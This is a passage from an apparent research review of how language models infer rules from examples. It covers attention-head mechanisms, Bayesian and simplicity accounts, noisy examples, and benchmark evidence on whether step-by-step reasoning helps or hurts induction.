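Task vectors reached 98% accuracy on copying, which is the case y = x, and 73% on antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as roughly the case y = −x. Real models are more complicated than these equations, and some two-way tasks were also hard with examples in the prompt. For English and French, accuracy was 54% with examples and 35% with the vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if its accuracy is close to the accuracy with examples and higher than the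 accuracy with neither examples nor a vector. By that standard, the upper-case and lower-case task needs more than one vector, although the model can learn it from a prompt.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They studied 34 models and found that induction heads formed early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Models with a single layer, which cannot combine heads from two layers, did not improve in this way. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form an induction head, these models improved too. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads took away almost all the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

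Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion after comparing induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Because some heads do both jobs, the researchers removed the strongest heads of one kind while keeping the strongest of the other. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy on ten-example tasks about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

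Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt counted correct answers to new cases. A mechanism that helps a model repeat names and phrases can have a large effect on the first measure but little effect on the second.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but they never saw the opposite change. They speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more complex mechanism.

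This suggests that larger models rely less on literal copying, but it does not show that they infer more rules. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and the tasks did not distinguish applying a rule from fuzzy matching or recalling known facts.

### A circuit for finding a simple rule

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied rule induction using patterns of arbitrary words, so that the words' meanings would not help. In an ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, as in "dog lamp dog", and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. After two complete examples, the model must finish a third that begins "cup moon". The answer is "cup" under ABA and "moon" under ABB. Llama 3 70B was right 95% of the time.

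Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, match the third word of each example to its earlier copy. They record mainly the copy's position ("first word") and not the word itself ("dog").
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, use these records to predict that the missing word will also be a "first word".
- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the first word of the unfinished example, "cup", and make it the answer.

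To check that the heads in the first two groups represent positions, Yang and colleagues compared prompts like "dog lamp dog … cup moon" and "lamp dog dog … moon cup". The answer to both is "cup", which is the first word of the final pair in one prompt and the second in the other. Moving a head's output from the second prompt to the first would change nothing if the head represented only the word "cup", but would change the answer to "moon" if it represented "second word". The heads they identified pushed the model towards "moon". Removing the most important heads of any one group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero.

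The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads (the correlation between scores was 0.13) but largely the same as the heads that produce function vectors (0.82). This is the most direct evidence that a language model can represent a relation separately from the words in which it appears. The separation was incomplete, because the heads' outputs still carried some information about the particular words. The task is also very simple, with only two possible rules and an answer that is always one of the last two words.

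*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) traced the same circuit in three smaller models as the number of examples grew. Google's Gemma 2 2B completed ABA patterns correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. Mostly the same heads were active throughout, but the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold. Wessel then copied the output of 16 of the 208 heads from a run with ten examples into a run with none, which raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 56%. The model completed the same unfinished pattern with its first word or its second, depending on which rule the ten examples had followed.

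Without examples in the prompt, a function vector raised accuracy to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel disabled the retrieval heads. The vector therefore supplies the rule, and the retrieval heads are needed to apply it. In this task at least, the examples seem to activate a procedure the model learned in training instead of creating a new one.

### When training produces a rule or a shortcut

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns to see when the models develop symbolic mechanisms. They swapped a model's internal representation of "first word" with that of "second word" and measured how often the model then gave the answer required by the other rule, which they called the flip rate. A high flip rate means the model uses an abstract representation of the rule.

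More varied training data produced higher flip rates. With two rules and a vocabulary of 100 words, models solved new problems but had a flip rate of only 5%. The rate was close to 100% with 500 or more words, and 95% with 100 words and ten rules. Some models with small vocabularies first learned a shortcut based on word statistics and developed the abstract mechanism only after much longer training.

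In another experiment, every word appeared only as A or only as B during training, so a model could succeed by memorising each word's role. Models still scored near the maximum on ordinary test problems, but their flip rate was almost zero. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, models trained with a small vocabulary failed, while those trained with a larger one still did well. A high score on familiar kinds of problem therefore cannot show which mechanism a model uses.

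The design of the network mattered much less. Even multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks without attention, showed the same signs of abstract rules. Large language models train on very diverse text, which should favour rules over shortcuts, but this is an extrapolation from small models on an artificial task. The small models also applied the rule differently from Llama 3, without symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Chan and colleagues add that findings about models with only initial training may not hold after post-training, which rewards correct answers and not just likely text.

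### Is in-context learning Bayesian inference?

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie and colleagues treat in-context learning as inferring the concept behind a prompt, whatever heads do the work. They represented training text with hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between unseen states. For possible concepts c, the model's prediction is

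P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts and Bayes' rule gives the last term.

The internal evidence partly fits a Bayesian account. A task vector could summarize which concept the prompt suggests, and Wessel's results look as if the model is accumulating evidence for a rule it could already represent. But neither result shows that the model weighs the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

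Some behaviour does not fit Bayesian inference well. A Bayesian learner might start out considering ordinary addition a billion times as plausible as a hidden rule that "+" means multiplication. If each example is twice as likely under the hidden rule, 30 examples would cancel that preference. Yet in O'Brien and colleagues' altered arithmetic, Qwen2.5 72B still got most problems with familiar signs wrong after 512 examples. Either the model gave new meanings of "+" almost no prior probability, or it did not combine the evidence in a Bayesian way.

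The order of examples is another problem. A Bayesian learner that treats examples as independent cases of one rule should reach the same conclusion in any order, but Dong and colleagues found that later examples influence the task vector more than earlier ones. Giving later examples more weight could still be sensible for a model trained on ordinary text, where topics change and recent sentences are often the best guide to what comes next.

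Researchers can make almost any result fit the theory by choosing a suitable prior afterwards, so the best tests use models whose training data they control. In that setting, some of Li and Webb's models moved from a statistical shortcut to an abstract rule after passing 95% accuracy, while still training on the same kind of data. This shows one limit of the theory, since knowing what an ideal learner would infer from the data was not enough to tell which mechanism a model was using.

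## How do models choose among several rules that fit?

Examples almost always fit more than one rule, so a model's choice depends on its biases as well as its ability. Language models tend to choose simple rules, but on harder problems they often give a rule too simple to fit all the examples, or several narrow rules when one general rule would be enough.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) gives the series a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the rule is "write the nth letter n times", but d if the rule is "write a once and every later letter twice". The two rules are about equally long, so neither is clearly simpler, and his test excludes the series as unfair.

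The test accepts a series only if every fitting rule close in length to the shortest one gives the same continuation. A rule counts as close if it is longer than the shortest by less than the shortest possible exception would add, so "the odd numbers, except the seventh" is not close to "the odd numbers". A plain list of the terms doesn't count either once the series is long enough, because the list gets longer with every term while the rule stays the same length.

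A rule's length depends on the language it is written in, as the "grue" problem showed. Hernández-Orallo uses ordinary language and measures a rule's complexity by how improbable a language model finds its wording. By this measure, "the kings and queens of England" is a simple rule, although it stands for a long list. He tested twelve models, the strongest of which was GPT5Sol. They did worse as the rules became harder to state and run, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success.

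### Why a model might prefer simple rules

One reason for choosing one rule over another that also fits is Tenenbaum's size principle, which favours rules that allow fewer possibilities. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why a simpler hypothesis can be preferable to a more flexible one that fits slightly better.

Training to predict text may create a similar preference. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual training objective is equivalent to a form of data compression. The model predicts each item from the ones before it, and training penalizes every bad prediction. A complicated rule usually takes more examples to learn, so more errors build up along the way.

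*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Some tasks used sequences in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. A rule based on the previous two symbols can reproduce any rule based on only the previous one, so both fit data produced by the simpler rule. Given such data, the networks consistently favoured the simpler rule. GPT-4 showed a similar tendency on logical functions.

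### One general rule or several narrow ones

Sun and Saparov, in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models can find the most economical explanation themselves. Their benchmark, InAbHyD, describes an invented world with some facts missing. One problem contains these statements:

- Rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists.
- Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist.

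The model is then given the observations that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all rainy, and must propose hypotheses that explain them. The intended answer is "dalpists are rainy". A model could also answer "rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy", which explains the same observations with three hypotheses instead of one.

In other problems, the model has to infer what kind of thing an individual is, or whether one kind belongs to another. Inferring from Jerry's properties that he is a dalpist is abduction, which explains particular facts and need not produce a general rule. The benchmark's overall scores therefore measure more than induction.

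An answer has weak accuracy if it explains every observation, and strong accuracy if it exactly matches the intended hypotheses. A third measure, quality, gives partial credit for economy. If H is the model's set of hypotheses, H* is the intended set and n(h) is the number of times the explanations use hypothesis h, then

q(H) = [Σ n(h) / |H|] ÷ [Σ n(h*) / |H*|]

when H explains everything, and 0 otherwise. "Dalpists are rainy" explains three observations, so its average use is 3. The three narrow hypotheses explain one observation each, so their average is 1 and their quality is 1/3.

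The formula rewards broad rules, which can be wrong about unobserved cases. For example, "Dalpists are rainy" also covers gergits, although nobody has observed one. "Everything is rainy" would also score 1, but it would fail on strong accuracy.

The seven models ranged from Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, to the newer GPT-5.4. With one missing fact and a single level of categories, they generally scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Scores fell as the hierarchy grew deeper. In problems with several missing facts, adding a second level cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, a typical problem had 47 statements, 20 observations and six to seven missing facts. Models still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time but rarely found the intended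 hypotheses.

Reasoning models did better but did not close this gap. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 consistently beat Llama 3 70B, and with shallow hierarchies their answers often explained nearly everything. But their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the hierarchy deepened. Adding eight solved examples to the prompt helped with deep hierarchies if the examples were equally deep, but simple examples made little difference. A prompt with a fixed reasoning template generally worked better than "let's think step by step".

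Some errors made explanations more complex than necessary. Models stated "every gomper is rainy" and then added "every dropant is rainy", which already followed because dropants are gompers. They also repeated observations as if they were explanations. Other errors had nothing to do with simplicity, such as reversing "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats".

Sun and Saparov conclude that models' hypotheses are less economical than people's, but they never asked people to solve the problems. Three annotators chose the best of three hypotheses they were given for each of 100 questions, and the quality score agreed with their majority choice 79% of the time. The annotators were told to prefer concise answers, so this agreement supports the score as a measure of concision but does not show how economical people's own hypotheses would be.

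### Rules that are too simple

A model can also oversimplify. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers that people and models gave to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which a hidden rule transforms coloured grids. For each wrong answer, they had a language model make small edits to a program for the correct rule, and kept the edited programs that produced exactly that answer. They found such a program for about half of people's errors and between 51% and 63% of the models' errors.

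One puzzle's rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most common wrong answer matched a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That program works for two of the three examples and doesn't involve comparing the shapes.

The editing method could shorten a program but not lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues also applied it to correct answers as a control. They measured how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than those for correct answers.

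| Model and reasoning setting | Puzzles solved | Extra shortening in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (high) | 72% | 18.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (medium) | 51% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (low) | 25% | 29.3% |

The less GPT-OSS reasoned, the simpler its wrong rules were. This suggests that a model sometimes gives a simple rule only because it stopped searching. However, the method cannot detect when a model adds needless exceptions, as GPT-4 did in Qiu and colleagues' study, because the exceptions would make its rule longer than the correct one.

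Few errors came from real ambiguity, where a rule fits every example but gives the wrong test answer. Such rules accounted for 6.7% of the errors that the programs reproduced for Qwen, and 3.0% for GPT-OSS at its low setting. Rules that fitted only some of the examples accounted for 40% and 20%. Most of the remaining programs fitted none.

### When some of the examples are wrong

Rejecting a rule that doesn't fit an example makes sense only if the examples are reliable. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models ten examples, some of them wrong, and warned them of possible errors. The models had to write the rule as a Python function, which counted as correct only if it gave the right output for all ten held-out cases.

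The tasks were ciphers, list operations, and addition in unfamiliar number bases. The table shows the percentage of tasks that models from 2024 solved when they wrote the function without reasoning first.

| Task and model | No wrong examples | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, GPT-4o mini | 31.3 | 28.4 | 23.5 | 19.7 |
| Lists, GPT-4o | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
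| Lists, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |
| Caesar cipher, GPT-4o | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| Caesar cipher, DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |

Accuracy on lists fell steadily. Part of the drop may come from lost information, because each wrong example replaced a correct one. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the Caesar cipher collapsed only when it answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step, it solved 80.5% of those tasks with one wrong example in ten, four percentage points lower than with none.

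A model's average score can stay about the same even when its results on many individual tasks change. Li and colleagues therefore calculated a consistency score, the share of tasks on which a model has the same outcome, right or wrong, with and without noise. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, solved 65 of 100 tasks with the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet, when there was no noise, and also 65 when there was. But 15 tasks went from right to wrong and another 15 from wrong to right, so its consistency was only 70%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which the score cannot separate from the effect of noise.

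If one of ten examples is wrong, the true rule fits only nine, so a learner that demands an exact fit will reject it. A rule that fits all ten must also reproduce the mistake, usually through an exception that will not help with new cases.

A learner can avoid this by allowing for error in the likelihood. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* to model 100 children aged seven to ten who were trying to open boxes with keys that sometimes failed. Suppose the right key works 80% of the time. A failed attempt then has a probability of 0.2 if the key is right and 1 if it is wrong, so each failure divides the odds that the key is right by five. If the learner assumes that the right key always works, one failure reduces the probability that the key is right to zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

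The children often retried a key that had just failed. Qin and colleagues' model fitted the children's progress best when it allowed for unreliable keys and could generate new hypotheses. In a separate simulation, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote and revised the hypotheses. The researchers did not treat these language models as models of how children think.

Li and colleagues' remedy for noise, Sample-steered Rule Refinement, works as follows:

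1. The model proposes a rule from each of several random subsets of the examples, and one from the full set.
2. A program runs every rule on all the examples and keeps the one that reproduces the most.
3. The model sees some of that rule's successes and failures and revises it. The program keeps a revision only if it reproduces more examples.
4. The process stops when the rule reaches a chosen level of accuracy or the model runs out of attempts.

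Subsets help because some contain no mistakes. If one of ten examples is wrong, a random subset of five will leave it out half the time. With 10% noise, GPT-4o's accuracy on lists was 57.2% with this method and 40.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Most of the gain came before any revision, since the best initial rules already solved 54.0%. But the method doesn't penalize complexity and still counts the wrong examples when it ranks rules, so it could choose a rule with a needless exception if the model proposed one.

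### Do models choose the rules that people choose?

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman compared models with people in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, using an earlier experiment about an invented word, "wudsy". People saw up to five objects of different sizes, colours and shapes at a time and chose the wudsy ones. They then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen while they judged the next set. They judged about 75 objects across 25 sets. The models received the same objects as text, such as "medium blue rectangle", with the correct answers for all earlier sets.

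Of the 112 rules, 34 depended only on an object's own features, as in "blue or a circle". The other 78 involved comparisons or the rest of the set, as in "the same colour as another object". The ten models dated from 2019 to early 2024. On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 did better than people on the feature rules (98.7% correct, compared with 93.2%) but worse on the other rules (73.7%, compared with 79.2%). Google's small Gemma 7B scored 78.4% on those other rules.

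The comparison model was a Bayesian learner that builds rules from logical parts such as "and", "not" and "there exists", with a prior that favours short rules. Its most probable final rule was equivalent to the true one for 82.4% of the feature rules, whereas GPT-4 stated an equivalent rule for 44.1%. For all other rules, the figures were 22.7% for the Bayesian learner and zero for GPT-4.

GPT-4 tended to give rules that joined several features together. When the rule was "circle or blue", it gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which is longer but equivalent. When the rule was "the same colour as another object", it gave a list of sizes, shapes and colours that matched only 39% of the labels it had seen.

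To compare individual judgments, Loo and colleagues further trained Gemma on people's answers. Gemma then explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects. It usually followed their learning more closely than the Bayesian model did, although that model had also been fitted to human data. When the researchers trained Gemma on the correct answers instead, it became more accurate but explained only 57.6% of the variation, so the close match came from learning people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. Gemma also matched people closely on 20 rules left out of training, but training hardly helped with rules about majorities and minorities, which used a concept missing from the other rules.

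A close match does not show that Gemma reasons as people do. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) trained a small network from scratch to imitate a Bayesian learner, then adjusted it using people's answers to the same wudsy task. The network predicted new answers better than any of 21 Bayesian models. Gemma, which started from ordinary text, and this network, which started from logical rules, can therefore both predict people well once they have learned from human answers.

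Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also join features into long rules, without a strong preference for short ones. But when Lake and colleagues fitted their network to people's answers, it moved towards simpler rules than the Bayesian prior favoured. Given 66 and 78 in Tenenbaum's number game, for example, the Bayesian model assigned a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6" and 0.05 to "even", while the fitted network assigned 0.46 to "even". This is indirect evidence against Loo and colleagues' suggestion, because it comes from a network fitted to people's answers and not from rules that people stated.

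Newer models resemble people more in the kinds of mistakes they make than in which puzzles are hard for them. In LeGris and colleagues' study, the most common error for both was basing a choice on the wrong feature, such as an object's position instead of its rarity. But the rank correlation between people's and models' success rates on individual puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models.

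## Does reasoning step by step help or hurt?

Reasoning step by step can help or hurt, depending on the task. In a set of games with hidden rules, GPT-4o found more than twice as many of the unusual chess rules as OpenAI's reasoning model o3. But o3 solved 45% of the hardest train puzzles in SLR-Bench, while GPT-4o solved about 1%.

### Games with hidden rules

The games come from Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They gave chess, Texas Hold'em poker, dice and blackjack a mixture of ordinary rules and special rules of their own, such as:

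- Chess: a piece moves any distance in a straight line, then exactly two squares vertically.
- Poker: a hand of five consecutive prime numbers beats three of a kind.
- Dice: a roll with a prime total beats every other roll.
- Blackjack: a hand with a prime total wins, even if it exceeds 21.

The models received records of play and had to state the rules in words. GPT-4o judged three times whether each stated rule meant the same as the hidden one, and the majority verdict counted. The main comparison was between four non-reasoning models and four reasoning models. The table shows average accuracy on the six ordinary and six special chess rules, and includes two reasoning models that Jin and colleagues added later.

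| Model | Reasoning model? | Ordinary rules | Special rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 99% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 93% | 31% |
| o3 | Yes | 99% | 17% |
| o1 (added later) | Yes | 99% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 (added later) | Yes | 97% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Yes | 96% | 14% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Yes | 99% | 11% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 99% | 9% |

The gap between non-reasoning and reasoning models varied across the special rules. On the rule that a piece jumps to the mirror-image position across the nearest blocking piece, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time and o3 35%. On the rule combining a straight line with a vertical shift, DeepSeek-V3 scored 48% and the January DeepSeek-R1 34%. Jin and colleagues report that the other two non-reasoning models, Grok-2 and Qwen2.5-Max, also beat their reasoning counterparts, and that the pattern held in all four games. The chess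 results are the most precise because each rule was tested 150 times, compared with 18 times in dice and blackjack.

Model size could have explained part of the gap, because the January DeepSeek-R1 was a 32-billion-parameter version, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Jin and colleagues also tested o1 and the May DeepSeek-R1 to make closer comparisons, and the gap remained.

These comparisons are between different models, so they do not isolate the effect of reasoning. Jin and colleagues also tried a step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o, which hardly changed its average on special rules (41.3% without the prompt, 41.6% with it). But they told the model to extract the rule first and then explain its reasoning, so GPT-4o may have chosen a rule before doing any reasoning.

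The scoring also raises doubts, since GPT-4o graded its own rules as well as those of other models. Three people checked its grades for 100 of o3's rules and agreed with all of them. GPT-4o therefore probably graded o3's rules accurately, but this does not rule out that it graded its own too high.

The judge accepted only the hidden rule, so it may also have marked down other rules that explained every move. The chess records show only where each move starts and ends, and a piece might appear just three times. For example, a move of one square sideways and two up fits both the special rule in the list above and a knight's ordinary L-shaped move.

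### How errors can grow along a chain of thought

To explain their results, Jin and colleagues treat a chain of thought as a series of steps. At each step, the model asks itself a smaller question, answers it and adjusts its current belief. If eₖ is the difference between that belief and the correct answer after step k, then

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ.

Here αₖ, between −1 and 1, measures how well the question addresses the model's remaining error. εₖ is the random error in the model's answer, and γₖ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model's belief shifts in response.

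Suppose γ is 0.5 and there is no random error. If α is 0.8, each step removes 40% of the remaining error. If α is 0, the step achieves nothing. If α is −0.5, the question is misleading and the error grows by 25% a step, roughly tripling after five steps. Jin and colleagues use the formula to distinguish three kinds of failure:

- The model splits the problem wrongly, so α is near zero or negative. One model looking for a chess rule asked whether the row and column numbers added up to a prime.
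- It solves a part wrongly, which the formula represents as the random error ε.
- It summarises wrongly, which the theory links to stopping too early or too late. One model worked out that a piece finished with a diagonal step, then wrote that the step was vertical.

About 90% of the classified errors from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok 3 Mini came from solving part of the problem wrongly. Half of all the errors involved unsuitable arithmetic. For example, a piece moved seven squares across and two up, from b1 to i3, as the straight-line rule allows. Instead of inferring that rule, the model calculated the direct distance, 7.28 squares, and concluded that the piece could reach any square within about eight.

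This kind of mistake is systematic, so random noise is a poor model of it. Jin and colleagues did not classify GPT-4o's errors, so their results don't show whether a model that reasons less makes fewer mistakes of this kind.

They also present a proof that the expected error always falls to a minimum as steps are added and then rises. Their own formula contradicts this when γ and α stay constant and α is positive. The expected squared error after N steps is then

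E(N) = C + (b₀ − C)ρ²ᴺ, where ρ = 1 − γα and C = γ²σ² / (1 − ρ²).

In this equation, b₀ is the squared error at the start and σ² is the variance of the random error. Since ρ is between 0 and 1, each step moves the error closer to C. If the error starts above C, every extra step reduces it. For accuracy to rise and then fall, something has to get worse in later steps, such as the quality of the questions.

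Accuracy often follows that pattern in practice, according to the studies reviewed in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) studied a simplified model trained on worked solutions to linear regression problems. They distinguish errors that accumulate from errors that each step amplifies, and find that whether long reasoning succeeds depends partly on how much worked reasoning was in the training data.

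### Prompts that recovered accuracy

Jin and colleagues tried one remedy for each kind of failure. To improve how models split the problem, they prescribed three stages: list the relevant items, propose rules and check them. To improve how models solved the problem, they supplied a sample of reasoning based on finding patterns, which included a statement that maths was unnecessary. To prevent overlong reasoning, they limited it to 1,000 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on the special chess rules.

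| Model | No remedy | Three stages | Sample reasoning | Token limit | All three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 22% | 45% | 30% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 18% | 36% | 17% | 41% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 11% | 14% | 31% | 18% | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 10% | 23% | 14% | 22% |

The sample reasoning helped most, and for Grok and QwQ it worked slightly better alone than with the other remedies. With all three remedies, o3 scored higher than the 41% GPT-4o reached without help, so o3's training to reason had not removed its ability to find these rules. GPT-4o might also have improved with the same help. In the other games, the prompt for the three stages may have hinted at some of the rules, because it mentions "a prime number sequence" as a property to look for, and several hidden rules involve primes.

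The remedies also raised o3's score on 20 competition maths problems from 9 correct to 13, so poorly directed reasoning is a problem outside induction too.

### When a direct answer works better

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 non-reasoning models on nine datasets of grids, lists, symbols and artificial languages. The models had to predict the output for a new case but did not have to state the rule. Average accuracy was about 30% with direct answers and 25% with a chain of thought. Two more elaborate reasoning prompts did worse, at about 22% and 20%. On two datasets, the advantage of direct answers grew as the researchers increased the number of examples from 3 to 15.

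One explanation for why step-by-step reasoning can lower accuracy is that the written reasoning separates the examples from the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer. When they instead moved the model's own reasoning in front of the examples, accuracy improved substantially but remained below that of direct answers.

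Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because on two datasets models did better after irrelevant text than after reasoning about the problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore also blame the rules that models infer and write out. On list functions and MiniSCAN, the task with made-up words, models were worse at inferring the rule than at applying a correct one.

A model could get the right answer after stating a wrong rule. One task's hidden rule was to keep everything after the first zero. Llama 3.1 405B wrote a Python function that turned [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93] into [89, 21, 53, 40], but then gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93]. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models also infer patterns without putting them into words, and that bad written reasoning can interfere with this unwritten inference. The result fits Lin and colleagues' finding that models did worse on scientific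 patterns when they had to state a rule first.

A "direct" answer can contain reasoning too. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 open models often wrote long responses even when told to give only the final answer. This probably had little effect on Zheng and colleagues' results, because their prompts included solved examples. In Ariel and colleagues' test on school maths, adding five solved examples cut the share of long responses from 44% to 4%.

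Zheng and colleagues also compared direct answers with the answers of three reasoning models on three datasets. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Small grids (MiniARC) | Artificial language (COGS) | Symbol patterns (RAVEN) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 24.8% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
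| o1-mini | 30.2% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 18.7% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 13.5% |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise the average scores, on which the reasoning models did no better despite writing about 40 times as much. But a reasoning model had the best score on both the grids and the symbol patterns. The reasoning models did worse most clearly on the artificial language.

### Why reasoning helps on other tests

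Reasoning models lead by a wide margin on several other tests of induction. On InductionBench, o3-mini far outperformed the non-reasoning models. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) had models play games in which they choose their own tests, and report that the best reasoning model succeeded 75% of the time and the best non-reasoning model 41%. In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* listed ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzle scores of 60.8% for o3 at its high setting, 16.5% for Grok 3 Mini and 4.4% for the non-reasoning Llama 4 Maverick.

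Comparing the same model at different reasoning settings gives better evidence that the reasoning itself helps. GPT-5 Mini on SLR-Bench and GPT-OSS 120B on ARC-AGI-1 each solved far more puzzles at the high setting than at the low one. Non-reasoning models can benefit too, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it reasoned step by step through Caesar cipher problems that included a wrong example.

Neither model size nor release date fully explains the conflicting results, because the ranking of o3 and GPT-4o reversed between the chess games and SLR-Bench. Size still matters, since the smallest reasoning models in FalsifyBench did worse than all the non-reasoning ones. But chain-of-thought reasoning can also hurt large models. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it cut Qwen2.5 72B's score on MiniARC from 23% to 7%.

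Differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation. SLR-Bench gives a model many trains and a precise language for its rules, so the model can test each candidate rule and discard those that fail. A longer search then has a good chance of finding a better rule. In Jin and colleagues' chess games, many wrong rules can fit three moves, so a longer search may only find more of them. For predictions like those in Zheng and colleagues' study, a model may not need to put the rule into words. This account fits the results, but testing it would require an experiment that varies both the number of examples and the amount of reasoning.

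Differences in how answers were judged may also contribute to the mixed results. In SLR-Bench, a program accepts any genuine rule that fits the trains, whereas GPT-4o, acting as a judge, accepted only rules that meant the same as the hidden one. The effect of reasoning length also seems to depend on the task, since a token limit helped o3 with chess while more reasoning helped GPT-5 Mini with trains.

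### Newer models

Reasoning step by step does not always hurt induction in the models of 2026. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), ARC Prize reported that this reasoning model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both its High and Max settings. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, its score rose from 88.3% at High to 90.4% at Max. The extra reasoning at Max brought little or no gain, but it did not lower either score.

Reasoning can still hurt newer models on some tasks. *MMR-Life* (2026), which tests reasoning across several real-life images, found that a chain of thought made non-reasoning models worse at inductive questions, and that a larger reasoning budget did not help reasoning models. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the characters in a text, Qwen3.6-27B was given four examples and scored 95.2% with reasoning mode off and 88.6% with it on. Reasoning mode made almost no difference for Gemma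 4 31B on four similar tasks. These tasks are only loosely related to finding hidden rules.

It is becoming harder to compare how models perform with and without reasoning. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, and models that do may reason anyway. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored only 2.7 percentage points higher on competition maths when it used a chain of thought than when it was asked to keep its answers short. The difference was 16.0 points when the researchers instead started the answer themselves and cut it off after a few words. A similar test on rule-finding tasks would show more clearly when reasoning helps or hurts current models.

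## Can models find a rule by choosing their own tests?

In most tests of induction, someone else chooses the examples. A solver who can choose them can also resolve ambiguity by asking about a case where two rules give different results. For example, asking about [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] distinguishes "swap the ends" from "reverse the list". In experiments with models from 2024 to early 2026, the best models found most hidden rules this way. Many others mainly tried cases that their current hypothesis already covered.

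### The 2-4-6 task

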